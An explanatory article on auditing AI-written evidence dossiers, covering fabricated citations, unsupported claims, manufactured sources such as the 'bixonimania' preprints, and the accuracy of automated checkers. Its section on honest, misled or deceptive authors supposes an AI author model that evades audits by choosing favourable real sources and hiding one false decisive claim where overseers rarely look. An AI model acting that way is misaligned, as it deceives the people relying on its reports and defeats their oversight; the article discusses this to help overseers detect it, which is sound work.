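# Checking evidence dossiers assembled by AI when the sources may be fabricated

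## What an evidence dossier is and how it can mislead

An evidence dossier is a written argument for a conclusion, in which each claim rests on cited sources. A hospital committee might use one to decide whether to stock a new drug, or a ministry to decide whether a pesticide should stay on the market. Analysts used to assemble these dossiers by hand, but AI systems now do it far faster. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced a tool that would draw on hundreds of online sources and do in tens of minutes what takes a person many hours. Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*, the documentation for a rival product, gives a time of several minutes.

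These systems, called deep research agents, search the web over many steps and write a long report with citations. A dossier's author model is the agent that gathered its sources and wrote it. The overseer is the person or institution that must decide whether to rely on the dossier. Overseers struggle to keep up because an agent can add a citation in a moment, while a person needs minutes to check one.

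### How a deep research agent makes a dossier

Products differ internally, but Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, reduce them to the same four steps: planning, retrieval, weighing evidence and writing. In planning, the agent splits the question into sub-questions and writes search queries for each. Some products let the user step in at this point. In ChatGPT, for example, the user can edit the proposed plan before the research begins, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*. In retrieval, the agent sends its queries to a search engine and opens some of the results, sometimes hundreds of times in one session. After each batch of pages, it may revise the plan to follow up a detail, switch to another angle or stop, so a page it reads early can influence the rest of the research.

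The agent then removes duplicates, decides which sources to believe and resolves conflicts between them. Luo and colleagues point out that most systems have no separate procedure for this and rely on the model's implicit judgment of which sources look authoritative, consistent and up to date. Finally, the agent turns the remaining material into a report with sections and citations.

A citation in the finished report does not even show that the agent opened the page. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, had two agents compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses, 18 times each. One of the two had a tool for opening web pages but never used it, and wrote all 18 of its reports from what its searches returned.

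In larger systems, several agents share the work: a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the condensed text into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a "telephone game" because facts and citations can both change at each handover. They sampled sentences from every stage of three open-source systems and compared each sentence with the material that stage's agent had received. In one system, MS-Agent, the searcher summarised one document at a time and made errors in 0.9% of the sampled sentences. The agent that wrote the chapters made errors in 61.6%, although it ran on a stronger model. These errors include missing and incomplete citations as well as invented content. Many of the errors seem to occur when agents combine material from many sources.

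Some systems add a reviewer agent that criticises the draft. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) warns that the reviewer often works from the same evidence as the writer. Such a reviewer can catch a contradiction in the text, but it cannot tell that the evidence itself is bad.

### Why the overseer cannot read everything

In an imaginary case, a hospital committee asks whether to adopt a new migraine drug, and the author model returns a dossier that recommends it, with 40 claims and 120 citations, three for each claim. That is fairly large, since Luo and colleagues mention dozens of citations in a report.

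Rasheed and colleagues argue that the main burden on a careful reader is tracing, or finding which passage supports which sentence. Hirsch and colleagues paid graduate students to judge sentences from AI reports, and each sentence took about ten minutes, even with the relevant material already in front of them. At that pace, a committee member would need 20 hours to check whether the 120 citations support their sentences, and more time to check whether the sources are any good.

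So most citations go unread. Luo and colleagues observe that a reader is unlikely to check any particular citation, and that a corrupted sub-conclusion can seem credible because of the dozens of correct citations around it. This matters most for a decisive claim, one without which the dossier's conclusion no longer follows. An example is the claim that the new drug prevents more attacks than the hospital's present one. The number of people with migraine is probably not decisive, and an error in it would do little harm.

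### Five ways to mislead

A dossier can go wrong at five points, and each calls for a different kind of check.

| What is wrong | Example from the migraine dossier | Check that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | The dossier cites a trial in a real journal, which never published it | Existence check: look for the source as the dossier describes it |
| The source exists but does not contain the claim | The trial is real but tested the drug on cluster headache | Support check: compare the claim with the passage |
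| The source contains the claim, and the claim is false | A trial report gives results for patients who never existed | Examination of the source and its data |
| Several sources are copies of one | Four news articles all rewrite the same press release | Tracing each source to its origin |
| Every source is true, but the contrary ones are missing | The dossier cites three favourable trials and omits five that found no benefit | A fresh search for what the dossier left out |

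The first two faults look alike to a reader who never follows the links, and people often call both "hallucinated citations". *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) reports that earlier studies put the rate of hallucinated citations between 11% and 57%. The two faults need separate tests. Rasheed and colleagues describe ChemCrow, a chemistry agent that planned correct syntheses but credited the reaction conditions to papers whose experiments had used different catalysts or starting materials. All of those papers would have passed an existence check. TrajectoryKit, another of the systems that Hirsch and colleagues examined, tended to attach precise, invented statistics to sources that did not state them, which is harder to spot.

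A support check also fails when the source is false. The source may contain an honest mistake, or it may be a manufactured source, which anybody can open but which someone made to support a falsehood. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes a manufactured source. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition, "bixonimania", and in early 2024 posted two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted before peer review) about it. By that April, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing the condition as real. Some scientists also cited the preprints, although at least one of the papers explicitly stated that it was made up. While the preprints were online, a dossier could have cited them accurately. To catch such a source, an overseer has to check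 its provenance, the record of who made it, when, and from what. For a clinical trial, the overseer may also need the individual-level data, which are the separate records (such as one row per patient) used to calculate the summary figures.

The same episode illustrates the fourth fault. Two blog posts and two preprints look like four pieces of evidence, but one team wrote them all. Sources are independent only if their errors don't share a common origin, and counting citations doesn't show whether they do. Luo and colleagues point out more generally that several web sources can agree and still be wrong.

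The fault in the last row is selective evidence, a set of true sources chosen so that the whole misleads. It can arise unintentionally. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, describe how an agent finds a supporting document early, searches for more of the same and stops before it meets the counterevidence. They tested a public research agent on 36 questions, each with a fixed pool of documents, and changed only the search tool's ranking, putting supporting documents first in one run and opposing documents first in the other. They scored each document from −1 (wholly on one side) to +1 (wholly on the other). The average score of the first two documents the agent read shifted by 0.58 between the two orders. By the fourth round of searching, the agent's queries differed between the two runs in 64% of the pairs. A report from either run could still cite all its sources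 accurately.

### What benchmarks leave unchecked

Developers test their agents on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method, but a good score is not enough to show that a dossier's evidence is sound. A survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), found that no current benchmark audits the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source. Existing benchmarks check parts of this chain. DeepResearch Bench scores the quality of a report and the accuracy of its citations separately. ReportBench compares cited statements with their sources and looks up uncited ones on the web. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that benchmarks for research agents had tested whether sources support claims without verifying that the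 cited web addresses exist.

Newer work has not closed the gap. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), which documents one such agent, acknowledges that the standard citation test measures only whether a page supports a statement, not whether the source is authoritative or every claim is true. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark from November, has an AI judge decide both whether the report's own citations support a claim and whether the claim is true given all the available evidence, including sources the report never cited. The judge may not use those extra sources to make up for a bad citation. This is an improvement, but the second verdict is only as reliable as the extra sources, which somebody would also have to vouch for.

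Ding and colleagues point out that tests which score a report claim by claim also miss any claim that the report omits or states too vaguely to check. For example, the migraine dossier could get full marks without mentioning side effects.

### Honest, misled or deceptive

How much a passed check is worth depends on how the faults got into the dossier. If the author model is honest, its errors will fall on trivial and decisive claims alike. They also tend to have common causes, such as a weak model at one stage of the pipeline, so one error is evidence of others. If three of ten randomly chosen citations in the migraine dossier fail a support check, the committee should expect many failures among the remaining 110. Existence checks and support checks are useful against errors of this kind. The committee can also trust the agent's records, such as the source list and research history that ChatGPT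 supplies, because an honest model would not do research just to make the record look good.

Suppose instead that the model represents its sources accurately, but somebody gave it false ones. Every reference exists and every passage supports its claim, so the dossier passes both checks. Luo and colleagues note that verifying citations can confirm that a report is consistent with its sources, but not that the content of those sources is true. In this case, the committee learns more from spending one hour investigating who ran the decisive trial than from spending 20 hours matching sentences to passages. The model's records are still useful because they show how it found the false source and what else it read on the way.

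An author model that tries to deceive is a harder case, because it can prepare for the audit. It would probably avoid inventing references, which are easy to catch, and would instead pick real sources that favor its conclusion or place a single false statement where a busy reader is least likely to look. *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator* (2026) demonstrates a basic form of this problem in simulated experiments. An agent that chose its own evidence could change a fixed verifier's conclusion, with everything else held constant. Ten clean citations that the model offers for inspection are therefore almost no evidence that the rest of the dossier is accurate. Ten that the overseer draws at random are better evidence, but they can easily miss a single false statement among 40 claims. The overseer also has to verify the model's account of its own search.

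The overseer rarely knows which of these situations applies. An invented reference is weak evidence of carelessness, since a competent deceiver would have avoided it. A set of references without errors is much weaker evidence against the other two situations.

### Sensitivity and false alarms

Two numbers describe how good a check is. Its sensitivity is the chance that it flags a bad item, and its false alarm rate is the chance that it flags a sound one. Suppose that 20 of the 120 citations in the migraine dossier are bad, and that the committee runs a support check with a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. The check flags 16 of the 20 bad citations and misses 4. It also flags 10 of the 100 sound ones, so 16 of the 26 flags, or about 62%, are correct.

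That last percentage depends on the dossier as well as on the check. If only 5 of the 120 citations were bad, the same check would flag 4 of them along with 11 or 12 sound ones, and only about a quarter of the flags would be right. In general, if b is the share of bad items, s the sensitivity and f the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

Now suppose the 20 bad citations accurately cite manufactured sources. The support check only compares each claim with the cited passage, and here they match, so it treats these 20 like the sound citations. It flags about 10% of them, or 2, by accident, just as it flags 10 of the 100 others. Its sensitivity has dropped from 80% to 10%, the same as its false alarm rate. When s equals f, the formula reduces to b, so one flag in six is right. That is also the share of bad citations in the whole dossier, so the committee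 would have done as well to pick 12 citations at random. The check itself hasn't changed, so a sensitivity figure means little until the overseer knows what kind of fault it was measured on.

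## Checking that cited sources exist

An existence check tests whether a source exists as the dossier describes it. It is the easiest check to automate because publishers and libraries keep large indexes of published work. The check can still fail a real source or pass an invented one.

### From the reference to a verdict

First, software parses each reference into authors, title, journal, year and identifier. For academic papers the identifier is usually a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that redirects to the publisher's page. Parsing errors can make real references look fabricated. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) withdrew an earlier estimate that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models did not lead to a source. İlter's first program read the references from PDF files, where it ran DOIs together with the text after them, and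 it extracted nothing from 16 of the papers. None of the 939 citations it flagged were fabricated. Using the papers' source files instead, İlter found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

Next, the software looks up the DOI and compares the title registered under it with the title in the reference. It also searches for the title in several indexes, such as Crossref (where publishers register DOIs), PubMed (which covers biomedicine) and Google Scholar. Titles rarely match exactly, so someone has to decide how close a match must be. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, scored each match out of 100, with 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and the year. Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared to have fabricated 56.8% of its citations when the pass mark was 80, but only 22.8% of the same citations when it was 65.

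Every index has gaps, so one is not enough. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) let GPT-5.1 consult three indexes before judging each reference. It wrongly flagged 48% of the sound references because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one index had no match. They recommend flagging a reference only when every index lacks it or when a record contradicts it. Without lookups, GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose from 41% on older papers to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025, and indexes are also slow to add new papers. In a dossier on a new migraine drug, where the main trial may be a few months old, a failed search is weak evidence that a reference was fabricated.

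Web pages have no DOI, so the software tries to open the address. If that fails, it looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. A copy means the page once existed and has since gone. If there is no copy, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* counts the address as invented, although the archive has missed some real pages. Many sites also block automated visitors. When the researchers opened 600 unclear addresses in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked.

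A person then checks whatever remains. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, describe a thorough manual search. They searched Google Scholar for the full author list and then the full title, and repeated this in Google, PubMed and two other databases. Finally, they opened the journal volume and issue named in the reference and searched the publisher's site. This last step is the most conclusive, because a journal's own table of contents has no indexing gaps. Manual checking clears most suspected references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, started with 464 candidates and confirmed 30 as fabricated.

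### Why a working identifier is not enough

A fabricated reference can have a working DOI, so a reader in a hurry who only checks that the link opens a paper will miss it. Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o in June 2025 for six short literature reviews on mental disorders and checked all 176 references. They could not trace 35 of them to any real publication. The model had supplied DOIs for 33 of these, of which 21 opened a real but unrelated paper and 12 were dead. On a benchmark of mostly constructed references, Kim and colleagues found that checking only whether the DOI worked caught 22% of the bad ones.

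Comparing titles as well as identifiers catches most of these, but not references that mix real and invented parts. Nine of İlter's 13 fabrications were of this kind. One cited Self-Refine, a real paper, with its correct preprint number but an invented author list and "with GPT-4" added to the title. The number leads to the real paper and the title nearly matches. İlter's automated comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine, and somebody found the other seven by reading the entries.

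Wrong authors are the most common error in references that still point to a real work. Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026), in *CiteAnchor*, traced 252 faulty references to the works behind them and found that 73% had only the authors wrong. Whether these count as "hallucinated" depends on the definition, and Kim and colleagues show that the choice of definition changes which checking tool performs best. For an overseer, a misdescribed source is much less serious than a missing one, because the committee can still find and read the paper. The error is still worth recording separately, because it suggests that the author model wrote the reference from memory instead of copying it from the page.

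### Invented references in published papers

An agent often takes references from papers it reads, so its dossier can contain fabricated references even if the author model invents none. The best-known measurement of the problem is an audit in The Lancet, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. It covered 2.5 million papers from January 2023 to February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. Software compared each reference with the record behind its identifier, put the mismatches through several filters, and then searched four databases for the title. A reference counted as fabricated only if none of them had its title, since otherwise just the identifier was wrong.

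The system flagged 4,046 of 97.1 million references as fabricated, in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one such reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026 (up to mid-February). The system's precision was 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 may be real. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) lists two larger gaps: the team did not estimate how many fabrications the system missed, and it left out references without a PubMed identifier. The team also could not establish the cause, and names paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) and deliberate misconduct as alternatives to careless use of AI.

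Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from PubMed Central and three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and tracked the share that matched nothing. Some real references always fail to match because their text is garbled or their sources are obscure. The unmatched share was stable until late 2022. They treated that level as the normal error rate and attributed the later excess to language models. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers social science and law. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, they estimate 146,932 invented references for 2025 in the four collections.

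This design estimates a rate for a whole population but can't show whether any one reference is invented. If, for illustration, 1.0% of references failed to match before language models and 1.4% failed in a recent month, the excess is 0.4 points out of 1.4, so the method gives every unmatched reference from that month the same 29% chance of being invented. The estimate also assumes that the old error rate hasn't changed. If authors began to cite more obscure reports for some other reason, the excess would grow even if no references were invented. Zhao and colleagues do find higher rates in papers whose wording suggests AI assistance, which supports their interpretation.

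Both audits cover papers in PubMed Central, but their estimates differ widely. At the end of 2025, the Lancet team found 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checked references per paper, that comes to 0.013% of references, roughly a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' figure. Much of the gap is probably because the Lancet audit could detect an invented reference only if it had an identifier.

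Journals and archives do little to remove these references. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85% of the non-existent references remained. The University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the Lancet audit, reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, and that some of the fabricated references had already spread to systematic reviews used in clinical care. A migraine dossier could therefore cite an invented trial taken from a genuine review article.

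Zhao and colleagues cite several press reports of cases outside the journals. Science reported on fake citations in a US government report on children's health in 2025. Hong Kong Free Press reported that a professor at the University of Hong Kong resigned an associate deanship in December of that year over AI-generated references. In April 2026 The New York Times reported that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had blamed AI "hallucinations" for errors in a court filing. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that the organisers of ACL 2026, a leading conference for specialists in language models, found citations to non-existent literature in more than 100 accepted papers.

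### Invented references in AI output

Fabrication rates are far higher in raw AI output, especially when a model recalls references without searching. Naser collected 69,557 citations from ten small and mid-sized models in four fields. Fabrication ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 at the strict pass mark, and from 9.3% to 23.8% at the looser one.

Naser also proposes ways to filter citations without looking them up. One is to check whether several models produce the same title. Titles that only one model produced were real 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles that three or more produced. Real titles recur because many models have learned them, while invented ones tend to vary from run to run. But related models may produce the same invented title, and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano shared more than half of their combined titles. More often, the filter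 would reject real papers that few models have learned. The confirmed citations in Naser's data were mostly to famous works, with a median of several hundred citations, so the filter would probably reject a recent trial of a new migraine drug.

The other filter is a classifier that uses only the reference's text, including the number of authors, the year and the wording of the journal's name. Given one fabricated and one real citation at random, it ranked the fabricated one as more suspicious 88% of the time. That figure fell to 67% on citations from Kimi K2.5 when Naser kept that model's output out of the training data. The training labels are also doubtful, because Naser trained the classifier to spot citations that missed the strict pass mark but classed 58% of those as probably real papers that narrowly missed it. The classifier's most useful feature is the number of authors, which is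 lower in fabricated references, so a model that invented longer author lists would get past it.

Newer and larger models do better, but they still fabricate references. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without web search. The five models released in 2026 fabricated the reference 35.3% of the time and got every detail right 31.8% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer about half of the requests. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were fabricated. GPT-5.5 got every detail right in 48.1% of its responses.

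Deep research agents can search, which sometimes helps them avoid fabricating references. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026), the mid-2025 version of ChatGPT's deep research tool fabricated no references, and 78% of its references were perfect. Web addresses are less reliable. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* tested ten models and agents from 2024 and 2025 on 100 research questions and found that they invented between 3% and 13% of their addresses. Google's deep research agent had the highest rate, 13.3%, and gave 113 addresses per question. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, and most of its dead links were to pages that had once existed. A dossier with 120 web citations would contain about 16 invented addresses at Google's rate and about 4 at OpenAI's.

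If the agent's search history is available, the overseer can also check the citations against it. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), which documents AI agents for the earth sciences, describes a literature review in which 7 of 21 DOIs had never appeared in the agent's search results. The agent's developers now check every DOI against what the agent retrieved. This check can reveal a real paper that the agent cited from memory and never looked at, which an index cannot. It requires a search history that the author model could not have edited.

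### Misses and false alarms

Several free tools now run the automated steps. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references, 33 of which were invented or had serious errors. Their counts give the following rates.

| Tool | Sensitivity | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% |

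HalRef flagged sound references slightly more often than bad ones, so it did no better than chance on this small sample. Tong and colleagues report much better results for their tool, CiteAnchor, which applies different rules to papers, books and web pages. Running on GPT-5.6 Luna, it caught 81% of the bad references in a test set of 3,356 and wrongly flagged 2% of the sound ones.

If 10 of the 120 references in the migraine dossier were bad, RefChecker would flag nearly all 10 along with about 56 sound ones, and the committee would have to look up more than half the list by hand. CiteAnchor would flag 8 of the 10 and only 2 sound ones. False alarms are a bigger problem for a conference that screens thousands of papers, because bad references are rarer there. Kim and colleagues calculate that if 2% of references are bad, only about 16% of the flags from the best independent tool they tested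 would be right. A committee checking a single dossier can accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer bad references.

### What gets through

All of these steps assume that an invented source leaves no trace outside the dossier. This is true of a careless model's inventions, at least at first, but Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works that are listed in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them. Their own method accepts a title if several papers have cited it, so an invented source cited that often would pass. The person doing the check should therefore look for the work itself, or at least its publisher's page, and not rely on an index entry.

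An author who wants to deceive can more simply post a fake preprint and obtain a DOI and a public page for it. The two preprints on bixonimania would have passed every step above while they were online. Citing a real paper for something it does not say is easier still.

The author model can also check its links before the overseer does. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* gave three models a tool that reported which of their links were dead, and the share of dead links fell from 5–16% to below 1%. This helps readers, but the tool tests only whether a page opens. A model that replaces a dead link with a live one may have written the cited sentence before it found the page.

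## Checking that a source says what it is cited for

After the overseer confirms that a source exists, the next step is the support check. The checker splits the text into single claims, finds the passage each claim relies on, and judges whether the passage supports it. Mistakes can happen at any of these steps.

### Splitting, finding and judging

Splitting matters because a sentence often makes several claims. "The new drug is safe and prevents more attacks than the old one" makes two, and a source may support only one of them. The checker also has to decide which claims a citation covers, since agents often put a single citation at the end of a paragraph. *Cited but Not Verified*, an audit of research agents, applies such a citation to all the uncited sentences before it. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models on medical questions, applies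 it only to the nearest claim. If a paragraph makes four claims and its one citation supports only the last, the first rule counts the other three as unsupported and the second counts them as uncited, so error rates from different audits are hard to compare.

To find the passage, software downloads the page and extracts its text, but this often fails. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), another audit of research agents, excluded about 15% of the cited pages from its calculations because they were missing or behind a paywall. Many trial reports are behind paywalls too, so a checker may have only the abstract of the migraine trial, and an abstract has little room for conditions and exceptions.

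The last step is to judge whether the source supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* uses a yes-or-no score and fails a claim if the source contradicts it, does not mention it or leaves the matter uncertain. Zhang and colleagues use four verdicts: fully supported, partially supported, not supported and contradicted. A competition described in *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026) has a separate label for sources that only share the claim's topic, and entrants must also identify the paragraphs that justify their verdict. The finer scales help an overseer because different problems need different remedies. A partially supported claim may only need rewording, but if the source contradicts a decisive claim, the dossier's conclusion no longer follows.

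### An exact quotation with a missing condition

Suppose the report of the migraine trial contains this sentence: "Among patients whose earlier treatment had failed, the drug prevented two more attacks a month than placebo." The dossier states that the drug "prevented two more attacks a month than placebo" and cites the report.

The dossier omits the restriction to patients whose earlier treatment had failed, so its readers will assume that the result holds for everyone with migraine. Text searches and relevance tests miss this error because the quoted words are in the report and the report is about this drug and migraine. The checker can find it only by reading the whole source sentence, listing everything that limits its claim, and looking for each limit in the dossier. The right verdict is "partially supported".

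How much the missing condition matters depends on what the committee is deciding. It doesn't matter if the hospital wants the drug for patients who have already tried everything else. But if the hospital wants a first treatment for new patients, the trial didn't study them, so the dossier may have lost its decisive claim. A checker given only the claim and the passage can find the omission but can't determine how serious it is.

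Human authors also cite studies for broader claims than the studies support. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, describes an article that said retinol levels in the blood had no association with later cancer. The study it cited had looked only at breast cancer. Mogull gives this as an example of a minor error, but it would probably matter to a reader who wanted to know about lung cancer.

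### How often human authors get it wrong

Researchers have measured such errors in medical journals since the 1980s and call them quotation errors, although most of the "quotations" are paraphrases. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that compared 32,074 quotations with their sources. They estimate that 16.9% were wrong. The rate did not improve between 1984 and 2022.

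The studies sort errors into three kinds:

- A major error seriously misrepresents the source. One article claimed that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, and cited sources that did not mention the syndrome. Baethge and Jergas put the rate of major errors at 8.0%.
- A minor error gets a detail wrong without overturning the claim, such as "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The rate is 7.8%.
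- A secondary error cites a work that merely repeats the finding, such as a review article, instead of the study that produced it. The rate is 5.3%. The claim may be correct, but the reader has to go one step further to find the evidence.

These rates add up to more than 16.9% because they come from different subsets of the studies. Results also vary so much between studies that the rate in a new one could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 46%. Identifying errors is partly a matter of judgment, but raters agreed well in the seven studies that measured agreement (average kappa 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The overall rate may be an underestimate, because Baethge and Jergas had to estimate how many quotations the reviewers had checked in 22 of the studies, and the error rate in those was 12.7%, compared with 21.5% in the others. Mogull had earlier found a rate of 14.5%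 across 15 studies of original research articles, leaving out secondary errors where possible.

At these rates, an ordinary human author would get about 20 of the migraine dossier's 120 citations wrong, about 10 of them seriously. Chance alone could easily put the number of serious errors anywhere from 4 to 15. A few mismatches are therefore not a sign of deceit, and the 8.0% rate is a natural starting point for deciding how many an overseer should tolerate. Errors that all favour the dossier's conclusion are also weak evidence of deceit, because honest authors often overstate their sources. Mogull's definition of a minor error includes drawing conclusions that the cited researchers were unwilling to draw.

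### Audits of deep research agents

*Cited but Not Verified* applied three tests to each citation: whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the claim's facts, numbers and dates. An AI judge decided the last two, after people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts. The audit covered 14 models and drew on a set of 130 research questions.

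| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to relevant pages, but the share of claims supported by their cited sources ranged from 39% to 77%. A reader who checks only that a few links lead to on-topic pages will think the report is much better supported than it is.

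The audit also varied how much two of the models could search. When GPT-5.4 could make only 2 tool calls (searches or page visits), its sources supported 78.6% of its claims. This fell to 45.9% at 10 calls and 16.7% at 150. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell more gradually, from 80.0% to 57.9%. The links and the relevance of the pages hardly changed. *Cited but Not Verified* attributes the decline to information overload, since an agent with more material has more chances to credit a fact to the wrong page. The decline may also occur because agents that search more write more detailed claims, which are harder to support. Either way, a long list of sources is no reason to trust a dossier more.

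The human and AI error rates are not directly comparable. The audit uses a strict yes-or-no score and a broad rule for which sentences a citation covers. Both lower the agents' scores, so the gap between agents and human authors is probably smaller than it looks.

These models are also no longer the newest. More recent figures cover a simpler task, summarising a document that the user supplies. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard from the company Vectara, on which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% in October 2026. Newer models did not always hallucinate less. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

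Auditing only the citations misses any sentence that has none. DeepTRACE covers these as well by comparing every statement in an answer with every source the answer lists. It builds two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the other marks which sources actually support it. Several of its eight measures come from comparing the two grids:

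- Citation accuracy is the share of citations that point to a supporting source.
- Citation thoroughness is the share of all supporting pairs, each a statement with a source that supports it, that the answer cites.
- The rate of unsupported statements is the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues give an example of an answer with seven citations, four of which are accurate, so its accuracy is 4/7. The support grid contains ten supporting pairs, so the answer's thoroughness is 4/10. The other measures include how many listed sources the answer never cites and whether it gives only one side of a debate.

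Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine search engines and research agents in August 2025. YouChat's agent had a citation accuracy of 72.3%, slightly below the 79.1% of GPT-5's agent. But 74.6% of YouChat's relevant statements had no support in any source it listed, compared with 12.5% for GPT-5. YouChat listed an average of 57 sources per answer, three times as many as GPT-5, and cited only about a third of them. An AI judge decided which sources supported which statements, and its verdicts correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.62 on 100 pairs), so small differences between systems are unreliable.

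### Tracing an error to its origin

A failed support check shows that the claim and the source don't match, but not why. Hirsch and colleagues worked this out for their three open-source systems by following each faulty sentence back through the agents that had handled it. They start with the agent that wrote the final report and compare the sentence with the material that agent received:

1. If the material does not support the sentence, the agent hallucinated it.
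2. If the material supports it only with the help of notes that had no citation, the agent relied on uncited input.
3. If the material and its citations are sound but the sentence has no citation, the agent dropped it.
4. If the sentence has citations, but not all the ones it needs, they are insufficient.

If the agent passes all these tests, the error must have started earlier, so they repeat the procedure on the agent that supplied the material.

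Of the sentences that needed citations, 58.7% had adequate ones in AI-Q, 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors began with the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of AI-Q's errors were hallucinations, and most of the rest were lost or incomplete citations. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. These percentages are uncertain because the automated method's classifications matched people's on 76% of the 50 sentences that people also classified.

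It matters to an overseer whether an agent lost the citation for a claim or made the claim up. If the agent only lost the citation, the evidence probably still exists somewhere in its records, and the committee can ask for it. There is no such evidence for a claim the agent made up.

The developer can also fix some of these errors easily. In AI-Q, the researcher agent's notes were much less reliable than the short extracts that its searcher copied from single documents. When Hirsch and colleagues gave the orchestrator those extracts instead of the notes, the share of adequately cited sentences rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on a larger set of questions. Adding an instruction not to use information without citations worked equally well.

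### Automated checkers

Checking takes people ten minutes a sentence, too long to check every dossier in full, so several companies now sell tools that automatically check whether a source supports a claim. Hobbs and Hinson tested one of these tools, GauntletScore. They founded the company that sells it, but they finalized the system and their testing plan beforehand and released the tool's verdict on every claim.

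GauntletScore breaks a claim into parts and gives multiple-choice questions to two AI models from different providers. Unless both are confident that the source supports the claim, it also uses a third, slower model. A fixed formula then combines the answers, starting from even odds, and counts a contradiction only if two models agree on it. For 20% of the claims in the test, the first two models confidently agreed that the source supported the claim, and they were correct 98.7% of the time. An overseer could reasonably check these claims last.

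The test set, LLM-AggreFact, contains 29,320 claims from 11 collections, each with a source text and a human verdict. Averaged over the collections, GauntletScore caught 77.2% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 18.1% of the supported ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones, was 79.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The best single model on the public leaderboard scored almost exactly the same. If 20 of the migraine dossier's 120 citations did not support their claims, a checker with these rates would flag about 15 of them and about 18 of the sound ones, so just under half of its flags would be right.

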